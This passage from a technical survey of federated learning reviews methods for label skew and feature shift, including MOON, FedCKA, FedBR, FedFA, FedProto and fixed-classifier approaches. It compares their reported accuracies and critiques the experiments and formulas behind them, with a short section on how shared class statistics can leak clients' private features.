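Here $n_{c,k}$ is the client's number of images of the class, and $m_0$ is a constant. A client with $m_0$ images moves the mean halfway, and a client with none keeps the shared mean. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$, FedGRC's client classifiers averaged 73.1 percent on a balanced test of all ten classes and 73.8 percent on clients' own test data. BTFL, a competing method, scored 29.6 percent on the balanced test and 89.5 percent on clients' own data. FedGRC also trains its extractor differently and uses features from several layers, so the classifier doesn't account for the whole difference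 in scores.

*FedCova* (2026) pools class covariances into a Gaussian classifier during training instead of afterwards. This avoids feature shift only if clients compute their statistics with the shared extractor before updating it.

### What class statistics reveal about private data

Luo and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the features of a pre-trained ResNet-50. An image reconstructed from a single feature vector was recognizable, but one reconstructed from the mean of three was not. They conclude that sending class statistics basically preserves privacy against this kind of attack.

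That conclusion doesn't cover very small classes, which label skew makes common. If a client has one image of a class, the mean is that image's feature vector. If it has two, with features $z_1$ and $z_2$, the covariance is

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12(z_1-z_2)(z_1-z_2)^\top$$

The server can compute $z_1-z_2$ from this, up to its sign, then add half of it to the mean and subtract half from the mean to recover both feature vectors exactly. The reconstruction test used only the mean, so it missed this leak. As a simple precaution, clients could withhold statistics for classes with few images, but this would lose information about rare classes.

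*PROTEAN* (2025), a study of network intrusion detection, reports that an attack on shared class means recovered an average profile of each class but no individual records. An average hides individual records only when it covers many of them. Individual feature vectors reveal more. In *FedDyMem* (2025), a study of image anomaly detection, an attacker tried to tell whether particular data had been used in training. The attack scored 0.75 on shared raw features and 0.60 on FedAvg's model updates, where guessing scores 0.5.

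Secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages, would hide each client's statistics. Guan and colleagues say that CCVR's calculation is incompatible with it, but a small change would make it compatible. For each class, clients could send the number of images, the sum of the feature vectors and the sum of their outer products $zz^\top$. The server can compute the pooled mean and covariance from the totals of these three quantities. Turazza and colleagues use the same sums for their classifiers with class-specific covariances.

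FedCOF is harder to protect because it needs to compare the clients' individual means. Goswami and colleagues describe a version with secure aggregation, in which the server returns the global means and the clients then send matrices of squared deviations. This version produces the same classifier, but it needs about as much communication as Fed3R and so loses most of the savings from sending only means.

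## Pulling local features toward the global model's

Other methods act during local training, whereas recalibration leaves the trained extractor unchanged. Every client in a round receives the same global model. Each client keeps a frozen copy of it and adds a loss term that penalizes differences between its own features and the frozen copy's. If all clients' features stay close to this shared reference, they also stay close to each other.

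### MOON

The best-known of these methods is MOON, which Li, He and Song (2021), in *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, proposed for image classifiers. For each training image, the client computes three feature vectors: $z$ from the model it is training, $z_g$ from the global model, and $z_p$ from its own model at the end of the last round it took part in. With $s_g$ for the cosine similarity between $z$ and $z_g$, and $s_p$ for that between $z$ and $z_p$, the contrastive loss is

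$$\ell_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_g/\tau)}{\exp(s_g/\tau)+\exp(s_p/\tau)}$$

The client minimizes its usual classification loss plus $\mu$ times this term. The temperature $\tau$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how sharply the term changes with differences in similarity. For $\tau=0.5$, $s_g=0.9$ and $s_p=0.5$, the two exponentials are $e^{1.8}=6.05$ and $e^{1.0}=2.72$, and the term is $-\log(6.05/8.77)$, or about 0.37.

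Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(s_g/\tau)$ turns the loss into

$$\log\big(1+\exp((s_p-s_g)/\tau)\big)$$

so only the difference between the two similarities matters. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 also give 0.37, although the features are then much further from the global model's. At the first step of a round, MOON even pushes features away from the reference. The local model is still identical to the global one, so $s_g$ is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero, and the only force left is the push away from $z_p$. The pull toward the global model starts once the features have moved.

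Li and colleagues compared MOON with FedAvg on ten clients, using a class-by-class Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$ and ten local passes per round. MOON reached 69.1 percent on CIFAR-10, against 66.3 for FedAvg, 67.5 percent on CIFAR-100, against 64.5, and 25.1 percent on TinyImageNet, against 23.0. They picked the best of four values of $\mu$ for each dataset, apparently by test accuracy, which favours MOON a little. But using $\mu=1$ on all three datasets would still have put MOON at least two points ahead. With 100 clients, 20 of them active per round, MOON's lead on CIFAR-100 was larger, at 61.8 percent against 55.0.

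Replacing the contrastive term with the plain distance $\lVert z-z_g\rVert$ gave 65.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below FedAvg, which makes the CIFAR-10 result look more fragile. On CIFAR-100, the same replacement kept most of the gain (66.9 percent). So on CIFAR-10, staying close to the global model didn't help by itself, and the push away from the previous local model seems to have been essential.

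The other ablation removes the projection head, two extra layers between the extractor and the classifier. MOON compares the outputs of this head, and Li and colleagues also added it to FedAvg to make the comparison fair. Without the head, MOON scored 66.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg scored 66.7 percent. On CIFAR-100, MOON scored 66.1 percent and FedAvg scored 65.0 percent.

### Later tests of MOON

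Other groups have since run MOON as a baseline, usually with different networks. Their gains are mostly smaller, and some are negative.

| Source | Dataset | FedAvg | MOON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Son and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.1$ | 44.0 | 42.9 |
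| *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.3$ | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* | CIFAR-100 | 42.5 | 42.6 |
| *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* | ImageNet-100 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

Son and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used data augmentation, but they left it out of their own runs because the settings weren't published. Leaving it out could explain why every method was less accurate in their runs, but it's less clear why it would shrink MOON's lead.

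*Relaxed Contrastive Learning for Federated Learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison, with each dataset divided among 100 clients, five of which trained in each round. On CIFAR-100 after 1,000 rounds, MOON's gain over FedAvg rose from 0.8 points at $\alpha=0.05$ to 7.3 at $\alpha=0.1$, 10.9 at $\alpha=0.3$, 12.1 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 16.6 with evenly distributed data. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.05$, MOON was 1.7 points worse than FedAvg.

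A method meant to correct label skew would be expected to show the opposite result. Overfitting is a likely explanation. Each client in this experiment has only 500 images, or about five per class when the data are even, and the pull toward the global model may keep the client's model from fitting the details of those few images. Li and colleagues found no such benefit on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with 5,000 images per client, where MOON with $\mu=1$ scored 73.6 percent and FedAvg 73.4.

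Methods that correct the classifier can help much more. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* reports 59.3 percent for FedAvg, 60.7 for MOON and 76.3 for FedRS, which restricts the softmax to the classes a client holds. This fits the calibration results, where most of the difference between MOON and FedAvg came from their classifiers.

### Which layers to match

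MOON compares features just before the classifier, where clients differ most. Son and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place for a penalty, because late layers differ even between clients with evenly distributed data, and constraining them may block helpful updates. Their method, FedCKA, constrains only the first two layers. It uses MOON's loss with CKA in place of cosine similarity, drops the temperature, and averages over the two layers.

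On CIFAR-10 with mild skew ($\alpha=5$), FedCKA reached 67.9 percent accuracy, compared with 65.3 for MOON, 64.4 for FedAvg and about 70 for a centrally trained model. Son and colleagues tried constraining from one to seven layers, and accuracy was highest with two. When they kept those two layers but replaced CKA with cosine similarity, accuracy was 66.7 percent. Roughly half of FedCKA's lead over MOON therefore seems to come from the choice of layers and half from CKA.

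The experiment on the number of layers used the mildest skew in the study. Severe skew makes late layers diverge more than they do with even data, and this extra divergence is the most worth removing. FedCKA's lead over FedAvg was also smaller under milder skew, at 1.3 points for $\alpha=0.5$ compared with 1.9 for $\alpha=0.1$. Repeating the layer experiment at $\alpha=0.1$ would therefore test the argument better. The differences between late layers aren't necessarily useful just because they arise naturally, since some could be noise from the order of the training images.

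CKA is a slightly odd choice for a training penalty because it ignores the order of the features. It can't stop a client from swapping two channels in an early layer, and averaging would then combine mismatched channels. Such swaps are unlikely because the clients start from the same model, which may be why using CKA caused no visible harm.

FedCKA is faster than MOON in large networks because it needs the frozen models' outputs only up to the second constrained layer. With a ResNet-50, a round of FedCKA took 751 seconds, compared with 639 for FedAvg and 1,689 for MOON. In the small network used for CIFAR-10, FedCKA was slightly slower than MOON.

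Chan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar measurements. Because accuracy was higher where deep layers were more alike, they try to raise the similarity of those layers. Their method, InCo, works on the server and adds nothing to local training. Clients agree more on the updates to early layers, so InCo uses these to adjust the updates to later ones. Let $g_0$ be the update to the first layer in a group of equally shaped layers, and $g_k$ the update to a deeper layer in the group. After evening out their lengths, InCo looks for the vector closest to $g_k$ that doesn't point against $g_0$:

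$$g=\begin{cases}g_k & \text{if } g_0\cdot g_k\ge 0\\[2pt] g_k-\dfrac{g_0\cdot g_k}{\lVert g_0\rVert^2}\,g_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For $g_0=(1,0)$ and $g_k=(-1,2)$, the result is $(0,2)$, which no longer has the conflicting part. Chan and colleagues say that in practice they apply the second line in both cases. Taken literally, that also turns $g_k=(1,2)$ into $(0,2)$, removing the part on which the two layers agree. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of passing knowledge from shallow layers to deep ones, so the reason for InCo's gains is uncertain.

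The gains are fairly consistent. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.5$, InCo raised FedAvg's accuracy from 64.8 to 67.8 percent and MOON's from 65.1 to 68.2. It also raised CKA between the clients' layers. But these clients had ResNets of five different sizes, and the smaller ones lacked many of the later layers in each group, so fewer clients trained those layers. InCo may have helped by making up for that. This problem doesn't arise when all clients have the same architecture, so the results don't refute Son and colleagues' advice.

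### Comparing models on shared artificial inputs

MOON compares a client with the global model only on that client's own images. If client $a$ has dogs and client $b$ has trucks, MOON constrains $f_a$ on dogs and $f_b$ on trucks, so it never constrains both on the same image. If both clients' features for an input $x$ were within 0.1 of the global model's, the two clients' features would be within 0.2 of each other, but MOON can pull both toward the global model's features for $x$ only if both clients have $x$.

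Guo and colleagues' method, FedBR, gives all clients a small set of artificial images for this purpose. By default, each image is a weighted average of randomly chosen client images. It belongs to no class, so its label gives every class equal probability. A batch of 32 images is enough (64 for digits), and sending it once at the start of training worked about as well as sending a new batch every round.

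The artificial images have two uses. The client trains its classifier to give them equal probabilities for all classes, which counteracts its bias toward the classes it holds. It also uses them to align features, with a small projection network $P$ that takes no part in classification. Let $x_p$ be an artificial image and $x$ a real one. The alignment loss has the same form as MOON's, with these similarities:

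$$s_1=\text{sim}\big(P(f_a(x_p)),\,P(f_g(x_p))\big),\qquad s_2=\text{sim}\big(P(f_a(x_p)),\,P(f_a(x))\big)$$

$$\ell=\log\big(1+\exp((s_2-s_1)/\tau)\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps:

1. **Find the gap.** The client changes only $P$, to make the loss as large as possible. This finds a projection in which the local and global features of the same artificial image look different, while the local features of artificial and real images look alike.
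2. **Close the gap.** The client changes the extractor to make the loss small in that projection, while also training the extractor and classifier on the classification losses.

Guo and colleagues argue that without the first step, the local and global features of an image soon look so similar that the loss has little left to correct. Their ablation supports this claim. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten clients at $\alpha=0.1$. The CIFAR-100 runs appear to include Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

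| Method | Rotated digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.5 | 59.0 | 46.4 |
| Balanced outputs only | 84.4 | 64.3 | 47.2 |
| Feature alignment only | 86.3 | 63.4 | 47.8 |
| Feature alignment without step 1 | 81.2 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| FedBR | 86.6 | 64.7 | 47.8 |

Feature alignment without the first step did worse than FedAvg on all three datasets. With that step, alignment accounts for nearly all of FedBR's gain on the rotated digits and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, balancing the classifier's outputs alone gives 94 percent of the gain. The effects of alignment and balancing overlap heavily there, perhaps because a less biased classifier also shifts the features less.

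None of these tests measures the distance between clients' features on real photographs. An average of many images is a blur, and two models can produce similar features for blurs but different features for faces. The default averages also reveal some information about the clients' data. For more privacy, clients can instead mix their own images with averages from an unrelated public dataset, which Guo and colleagues found could work even better.

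**Virtual Homogeneity Learning** (VHL) also gives clients shared artificial data, but with class labels. As Guo and colleagues describe it, clients pull the features of their real images toward those of artificial images with the same label. VHL is close to the class-anchor methods because its reference is a set of labelled examples instead of the global model. It needs examples of every class, and its published code suggests 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for CIFAR-100.

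In Guo and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, VHL scored 61.2 percent with 2,000 images and FedBR scored 64.6 percent with 32 images. They ran VHL with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap. In another of their tests, VHL made clients' local models much better at classes missing from their data, but almost none of that improvement remained after averaging. On a balanced test set, local models scored 32.8 percent with VHL and 21.0 percent with FedAvg, while the averaged models scored 46.8 and 46.4 percent. The caption for these results names CIFAR-10, though the averaged scores match the paper's CIFAR-100 results.

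### Clients without labels

Feature shift could be worse when clients have no labels. A common way to learn features from unlabelled images is to make two altered versions of each image, then train the model to give those versions similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. Li and colleagues mention a federated method of this kind, and Seo and colleagues describe another, FedEMA, for data collected on edge devices.

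The loss in such methods depends only on the similarities between one model's own features. For any rotation $R$, $\text{sim}(Rz_i,Rz_j)=\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)$, so rotating all of a model's features leaves its loss unchanged. Two clients can therefore reach equally good solutions in different coordinate systems, and averaging can cancel their weights, as in the earlier example of two models with opposite signs.

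In supervised training, the classifier limits how far features rotate, because rotated features no longer fit the weight vectors the server sent. Without labels, the clients' coordinates stay aligned only because the clients start from the same model, and nothing in the loss corrects a rotation $R$ that has already happened. Comparing local features with the global model's would correct it, since $\text{sim}(Rz,z_g)$ changes with $R$. The case for a MOON-like term is therefore stronger here than in supervised learning, but MOON's experiments all use labels and can't test this.

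### Feature distillation, feature norms and feedback alignment

Newer methods constrain less of the model or constrain it in other ways. Kim's (2026) dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, presents two of them, FedDr+ and FedFN.

**FedDr+** gives all clients the same fixed classifier and trains the extractor with a loss called dot-regression:

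$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(f(x),\varphi_y)-1\big)^2$$

Dot-regression loss turns each feature vector toward the weight vector of its own class. Unlike the usual loss, it has no term that pushes the vector away from other classes. Kim found that it aligned features better for the classes a client had, but disturbed the features of classes the client lacked, and the averaged model was less accurate than with the usual loss. FedDr+ therefore adds feature distillation, which penalizes the distance between the local and global models' features.

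On clients' own CIFAR-100 test data at $\alpha=0.1$, the FedDr+ global model scored 45.8 percent, compared with 33.7 for FedAvg and 38.7 for FedBABU, which also freezes the classifier. These scores don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the methods also differ in the classification loss. A client can compute the distillation penalty only on its own images, so any protection for classes it lacks is indirect and works only to the extent that the same parameters produce the features of those classes and the ones it has.

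**FedFN** deals with the length of feature vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. In MOON's loss, a client whose features point in the same direction as the global model's but are twice as long still has a similarity of 1. Kim trained 100 clients on CIFAR-10, each with at most two classes, and found that local models gave their own classes longer feature vectors than the global model gave to images in general. A similar imbalance in the classifier's weight vectors faded as the learning rate fell, but the gap in feature length remained, and it was larger when the skew was stronger.

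FedFN removes the gap in feature length by dividing every feature vector by its length before the classifier uses it. All lengths then equal 1, so FedFN doesn't need the global model as a reference. With two classes per client, FedFN scored 77.8 percent and FedAvg scored 74.2 percent. With up to ten classes per client, they scored 83.8 and 82.0 percent.

The second comparison is less favourable to FedFN than it looks, because FedFN used a learning rate of 0.03 and FedAvg used 0.01. In Kim's grid search, FedAvg with a rate of 0.03 reached 84.4 percent, more than FedFN. The advantage with two classes per client is better supported. FedAvg's best result in the search was 75.1 percent, and it failed to converge at the settings FedFN used. Kim also found that normalizing features improved a centrally trained model on CIFAR-100, so some of FedFN's benefit may be unrelated to differences between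 clients.

**Feedback alignment** (FLFA, December 2025) sends the error signal in one layer backward through the global model's weights. It adds no penalty, and the clients' features can still differ. FLFA adds at most about 2 percent to FedAvg's training time, while MOON adds about 70 percent. The global weights need to be rescaled, because without rescaling, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 65.2 percent, below FedAvg's 65.8.

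*Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* also reports that class means were further apart with FLFA, while the spread within classes stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, accuracy rose by just over two points. Adding FLFA to MOON helped on ImageNet-100 (42.6 to 44.6 percent) but made no difference on CIFAR-10. Users of the method must choose between the layer where clients' gradients agree most and the one where they agree least, and the better choice depends on how far the clients drift.

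### Whether the global model's features are a better target

Li and colleagues justify MOON on the premise that the global model has better features than a client trained on skewed data. They support this with t-SNE plots in which each class is less spread out under the global model than under a local one. Zhu and colleagues' linear probes are stronger evidence, but the averaged model's advantage in those probes was on other clients' image styles. MOON pulls features toward the global model's on the client's own images, where the client's features already worked well.

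When a model is trained from scratch, the global model in the first round is a random network, so its features are a poor target. Pulling local features strongly toward them slows learning. With 100 clients and a pull weight of $\mu=10$, MOON trailed the other methods at the start and overtook them later. FLFA likewise reduced client drift mainly after the early rounds. Li and colleagues keep $\mu$ constant, but a weight that starts near zero and grows would be a natural remedy.

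A pull toward the global model can also hold back useful learning, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose client $k$'s data would move some feature by $t_k$ during a round, and the client minimizes

$$\tfrac12(m-t_k)^2+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\,m^2$$

where $m$ is the actual movement. The solution is $m=t_k/(1+\mu)$. With $\mu=1$, every client moves half as far, so the differences between clients are halved, but so is the movement they all agree on. In this case the penalty does nothing that a smaller step wouldn't do.

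The slower movement hurts rare classes most. If only one of ten equal clients has a class and the others don't change its features, averaging keeps a tenth of that client's movement. The remaining distance to the right features then shrinks by 10 percent per round without a penalty and by 5 percent with $\mu=1$, so covering 90 percent of the distance takes 45 rounds instead of 22.

MOON's loss is not a squared distance, and this calculation leaves out its push away from the previous local model. Li and colleagues also found that MOON outperformed FedAvg at every number of local passes they tried, so it isn't simply equivalent to shorter training. A fair comparison still requires tuning FedAvg's learning rate and number of local steps as carefully as $\mu$.

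The reference also depends on which clients the server has just averaged. In one test at $\alpha=0.3$, Seo and colleagues let 2 percent of clients take part in each round. With 100 clients, MOON scored 75.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg scored 78.1. With 500 clients, MOON scored 78.1 and FedAvg 72.1. A likely cause of the reversal is that the server averages only two models per round with 100 clients but ten with 500, and an average of two skewed models is a poor target. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that MOON suffers because the previous local models are out of date, but this can't explain the reversal, since a client waits 50 rounds on average between turns in both cases.

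Seo and colleagues argue that clients shouldn't align with the global model, because it isn't optimal. Their method, FedRCL, compares images within a client's batch. It pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. It also adds a penalty when the features of two same-class images become too similar. Without that penalty, the features collapsed into too few directions and early training was slow. The full method applies the loss at five depths of the network, but a version that applies it only at the last layer is closer to MOON. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 1,000 rounds, with five of 100 clients per round.

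| $\alpha$ | FedAvg | MOON | FedRCL, last layer | FedRCL, five depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 63.5 |
| 0.6 | 49.3 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 64.1 |

With mild skew, MOON beats the last-layer version of FedRCL, so the global model is a useful target. With severe skew, it is nearly useless. The losses differ in more than their reference, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, but the pattern makes sense because label skew also damages the averaged model, giving clients a worse target. The last column also complicates Son and colleagues' advice about layers, since constraining features at every depth helped at all four levels of skew. However, that loss doesn't require clients to match any other model's features, so it can shape late layers without forcing them to be the same.

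## Giving every client the same target for each class

The global model is an imperfect reference for local training because it changes every round and label skew damages it too. Other methods instead give clients one point in feature space for each class, called a class anchor. Every client trains its extractor to place images of a class near that class's anchor, so clients have the same targets even if they have no images in common. Anchors are also small, taking 5,120 numbers for ten classes and 512 features.

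### FedFA's feature anchors

Zhou and colleagues designed FedFA to break the cycle they had described between diverging features and diverging classifiers, so it uses the anchors to correct both. (Federated Feature Augmentation has the same abbreviation but is a different method.) Before training, the server chooses an anchor $a_c$ of length 1 for each class, with all anchors perpendicular to each other. A round then has five steps:

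1. The server sends the global model and the anchors to the clients.
2. For each batch, the client takes a gradient step on the usual loss plus $\mu\lVert f(x)-a_y\rVert^2$, where $y$ is the image's class and $\mu=0.1$.
3. The client then feeds the anchors into its classifier, as if they were the features of one image per class. It takes a gradient step on the classifier alone, with the loss
$$-\frac1C\sum_{c}\log\frac{\exp(\varphi_c\cdot a_c)}{\sum_k\exp(\varphi_k\cdot a_c)}$$
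4. The anchors stay fixed during local training, but the client records the mean features of each class. At the end it blends the means from its last two passes equally.
5. The server averages the models and the blended means. The averaged means become the next anchors.

Step 3 counteracts the effect of missing classes, because the cat anchor pulls on the weight vector for cats even at a client without cats. In the earlier example where each client has one image of its own class and trains both parts of the model for one step, the clients' weight vectors for class 1 end up 0.38 apart. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), one calibration step of size 1 reduces this distance to 0.32.

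Step 5 weights each client by its total number of images, not by how many images of the class it has. A client with no images of the class apparently returns the old anchor, so if only two of ten clients with equally many images have cat images, the cat anchor moves only a fifth of the way toward the mean of the anchors those two return.

### FedFA's accuracy

The main experiments ran for 200 rounds with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. For label skew, each client held either two classes or a share of the data drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. For input shift, each client held digits from one of the five collections in Mixed Digits, or handwritten characters from EMNIST. The table gives accuracy in percent.

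| Data | FedAvg | MOON | FedFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, two classes per client | 74.6 | 74.3 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 36.1 | 35.9 | 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.5$ | 48.7 | 48.7 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 59.7 | – | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.1$ | 21.8 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-100, even data | 25.4 | – | 33.9 |
| EMNIST, input shift | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| Mixed Digits, input shift | 82.7 | 81.5 | 90.7 |
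| Mixed Digits, input shift and two classes per client | 56.1 | 55.4 | 83.5 |

These gains are large, but some of them have little to do with differences between clients. On CIFAR-100, FedFA gains 8.6 points with even data and only 2.3 at $\alpha=0.1$. The gains also depend on the optimizer. In a second set of runs that added momentum, FedFA's lead over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.7 points to 0.5 at $\alpha=0.5$, and from 16.6 to 9.1 with two classes per client. FedAvg was probably far from fully trained in the main experiments, and FedFA learns faster, partly because its classifier takes two gradient steps per batch instead of one. This faster learning probably explains much less of the lead under severe label skew than under mild skew.

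The input-shift result has a similar problem. FedAvg's published accuracy on Mixed Digits is 82.66 percent both with and without the shift. If both figures are right, the shift didn't lower FedAvg's accuracy, so FedFA's eight-point gain can't come from recovering accuracy lost to the shift.

### Anchors without calibration

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | FMNIST, two classes | Mixed Digits | Mixed Digits, two classes |
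|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.6 | 82.7 | 56.1 |
| Anchor loss, no calibration | 78.1 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| Calibration, anchors never updated | 81.9 | 88.7 | 76.8 |
| Full FedFA | 84.1 | 90.9 | 83.7 |

Pulling features toward shared points helps a little under label skew, but it makes the model worse than FedAvg when only the inputs shift. Calibration adds 6 to 22 points. Most of the method's accuracy comes from the classifier, although the method is best known for aligning features.

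Calibrating during training also helped much more than calibrating afterwards. In another FMNIST comparison, the uncalibrated model scored 76.8 percent. Calibrating once after training gave 76.9, calibrating after every pass gave 82.1, and calibrating after every batch gave 84.9. The calibration therefore seems to work by changing how the extractor trains, since a client with a better classifier trains its extractor to produce better features. The evidence would be stronger if the calibration after training had used more than ten anchor points. It would have been fairer to apply CCVR, the earlier method that samples artificial features, to the uncalibrated model.

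Zhou and colleagues also prove that FedFA's classifier gradients are smaller than FedAvg's, which they describe as a smoother loss. The proof assumes, without showing, that both methods' features lie exactly on the anchors. It also assumes that calibration makes the classifier more accurate. Smaller errors give smaller gradients, so the result follows almost directly from this second assumption.

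### Where the targets come from

FedFA starts with preset points as the class targets, then replaces them with averages of the clients' features. Other methods use only preset points or only averages, or put the target in the classifier itself.

**Averaged class means.** In *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021), each client computes the mean feature vector of each class, called its prototype, and sends it to the server. The server averages the prototypes by class and returns the averages. Each client then trains with an added penalty on the distance between its own prototypes and the shared ones. To classify an image, the client picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. The server never averages models, so clients can use different architectures.

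The published averaging formula contains a mistake. It weights each client by its share of the class's images, so the weights already sum to 1, but it then divides by the number of clients. If two clients both had the prototype (2, 0), the formula would give an average of (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). Leaving out the division corrects this.

The server can choose the target points before training and keep them fixed. AlignFed does this, as does FedFA when its anchors are never updated. If the points are perpendicular, all classes count as equally different. *Cross-Silo Feature Space Alignment for Federated Learning on Clients with Imbalanced Data* (Qi, Meng and colleagues, AAAI 2025) takes the points from a language model instead. Its method, FedFSA, uses the embedding of "a photo of" followed by the class name from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These targets can place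 cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. They also add knowledge that is not in any client's data.

**Fixed classifiers.** Local training already pulls features toward the classifier's weight vectors, so fixing these vectors gives all clients the same targets without an extra penalty. It also removes the part of the averaging error that comes from differing classifiers. *SphereFed* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses perpendicular weight vectors $w_c$ of length 1 and scales every feature vector $z$ to length 1.

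With these lengths, the usual softmax loss works badly. Even a perfect feature vector scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so with 100 classes the predicted probability of the right class is only $e/(e+99)$, or 2.7 percent. Multiplying the scores by a constant would fix this, but the constant needs tuning, and clients that learned their own constants could drift apart. SphereFed uses the squared error instead:

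$$\frac1C\lVert Wz-e_y\rVert^2=\frac1C\big(\lVert Wz\rVert^2-2\,w_y\cdot z+1\big)$$

The rows of $W$ are the weight vectors, and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If there are as many features as classes, $\lVert Wz\rVert=1$ and the loss is $\frac2C(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image's features and its target. After training, the server refits the classifier by least squares, using sums that the clients compute with the final shared extractor. Dong and colleagues report that SphereFed improves several existing federated methods by up to 6 percent.

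**Equally spaced vectors.** Late in ordinary training on balanced data, the features of each class tend to gather at their mean, and the class means spread out evenly. This is called neural collapse. *No Fear of Classifier Biases*, by Li and colleagues, introduces FedETF, which fixes the classifier in that arrangement from the start. The cosine between any two of its $C$ weight vectors is $-1/(C-1)$, the widest equal spacing possible. The angle is 96.4 degrees with ten classes and 90.6 with 100.

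This angle is close to SphereFed's 90 degrees, and with a softmax loss the two designs are nearly the same classifier. Subtracting the mean weight vector from perpendicular vectors gives the equally spaced arrangement, with each vector shortened by a factor of $\sqrt{1-1/C}$. The subtraction changes every class score for a given input by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The choice between the two designs is therefore unlikely to matter much compared with fixing the classifier at all.

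Qi and colleagues compared several of these methods at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. "Text targets only" is FedAvg with the CLIP targets but without the rest of FedFSA.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 clients | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | CIFAR-100, 5 clients | CIFAR-100, 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 57.6 |
| MOON | 71.4 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 58.8 |
| FedETF | 73.0 | 70.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 |
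| Text targets only | 72.1 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| FedFSA | 74.5 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 62.4 |

Equally spaced vectors beat the text targets in three of the four settings, although they contain no information about what the classes are. Both kinds of target beat MOON, but their gains over FedAvg are modest, at about one to three points.

Most of FedFSA's lead comes from its second stage. Each client groups the features of each class into a few clusters, adds random noise to the cluster centres, and sends them to the server. For rare classes, the spread of the noise is based partly on a common class. The server then trains a new projection and classifier on these noisy centres, and also trains the projection to reproduce the angles and distances between the text targets. This stage raised accuracy by 2.8 to 3.6 points without text targets in local training, and adding them there raised it by another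 0.8 to 1.3 points.

### Whether means from different extractors can be averaged

Averaging class means across clients assumes that a given position in feature space means the same thing at every client. Sharing a set of labels doesn't guarantee this, although Tan and colleagues argue that it allows clients to share an embedding space. In the earlier example, two clients had the same labels but swapped features, so their pooled means for cats and dogs coincided and were useless.

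Suppose the clients' extractors start from unrelated weights, and each client's class means have length 1 and point in independent random directions. In a high-dimensional space, two class means at one client are then about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. Averaging each class's means over $m$ clients reduces this distance to about $\sqrt{2/m}$. With 20 clients, the distance is about 0.32, so the shared targets for different classes lie close together and hold little information.

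Repeating the procedure doesn't fix this by itself. If every client moves its class mean the same fraction of the way to the average, the average doesn't change, so the clients come to agree on targets that are too close together. The classification loss then has to separate the classes while the penalty keeps the clients in agreement. This may well work, because any set of separated points can serve as a coordinate system if all the clients share it. But in early rounds the targets reflect chance more than anything the clients have learned. The convergence analysis in *FedProto* bounds each client's loss, which can fall while the clients' features still disagree.

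The problem is much smaller when the server also averages the models. All extractors then start the round with the same coordinates, so the class means that clients compute after local training differ by only one round of feature shift. The problem disappears if clients compute their means with the shared extractor before training it, as CCVR does. Preset points and fixed classifiers avoid it because they require no averaging.

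Two comparisons fit this account. In *FedPall*, Zhang and colleagues report that when clients kept their own models, FedProto was about as accurate as training each client alone: 61.4 against 62.5 percent on Office-10, 58.4 against 58.7 on PACS, and 85.9 against 84.9 on digits. In *Mitigating Domain Shift in Federated Learning via Intra- and Inter-Domain Prototypes*, Le, Tun and colleagues (2025) added parameter averaging to FedProto, which then beat FedAvg by 0.4 points on digits, 7.5 on Office-10 and 3.0 on PACS. The experiments differ in too many other ways to credit the common start alone for the difference.

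The same question arises in FedFSA, where the server trains one projection for all the features it receives from different local models. If one client's model gives cats the same features that another's gives dogs, no single projection can separate the two classes. The text targets reduce this risk by aligning the clients' features beforehand.

### Prototype methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses on input shift, which these papers usually call domain shift. It mostly uses three benchmarks: PACS, a mix of digit collections called Digits, and Office-10, which has ten kinds of objects from four image sources.

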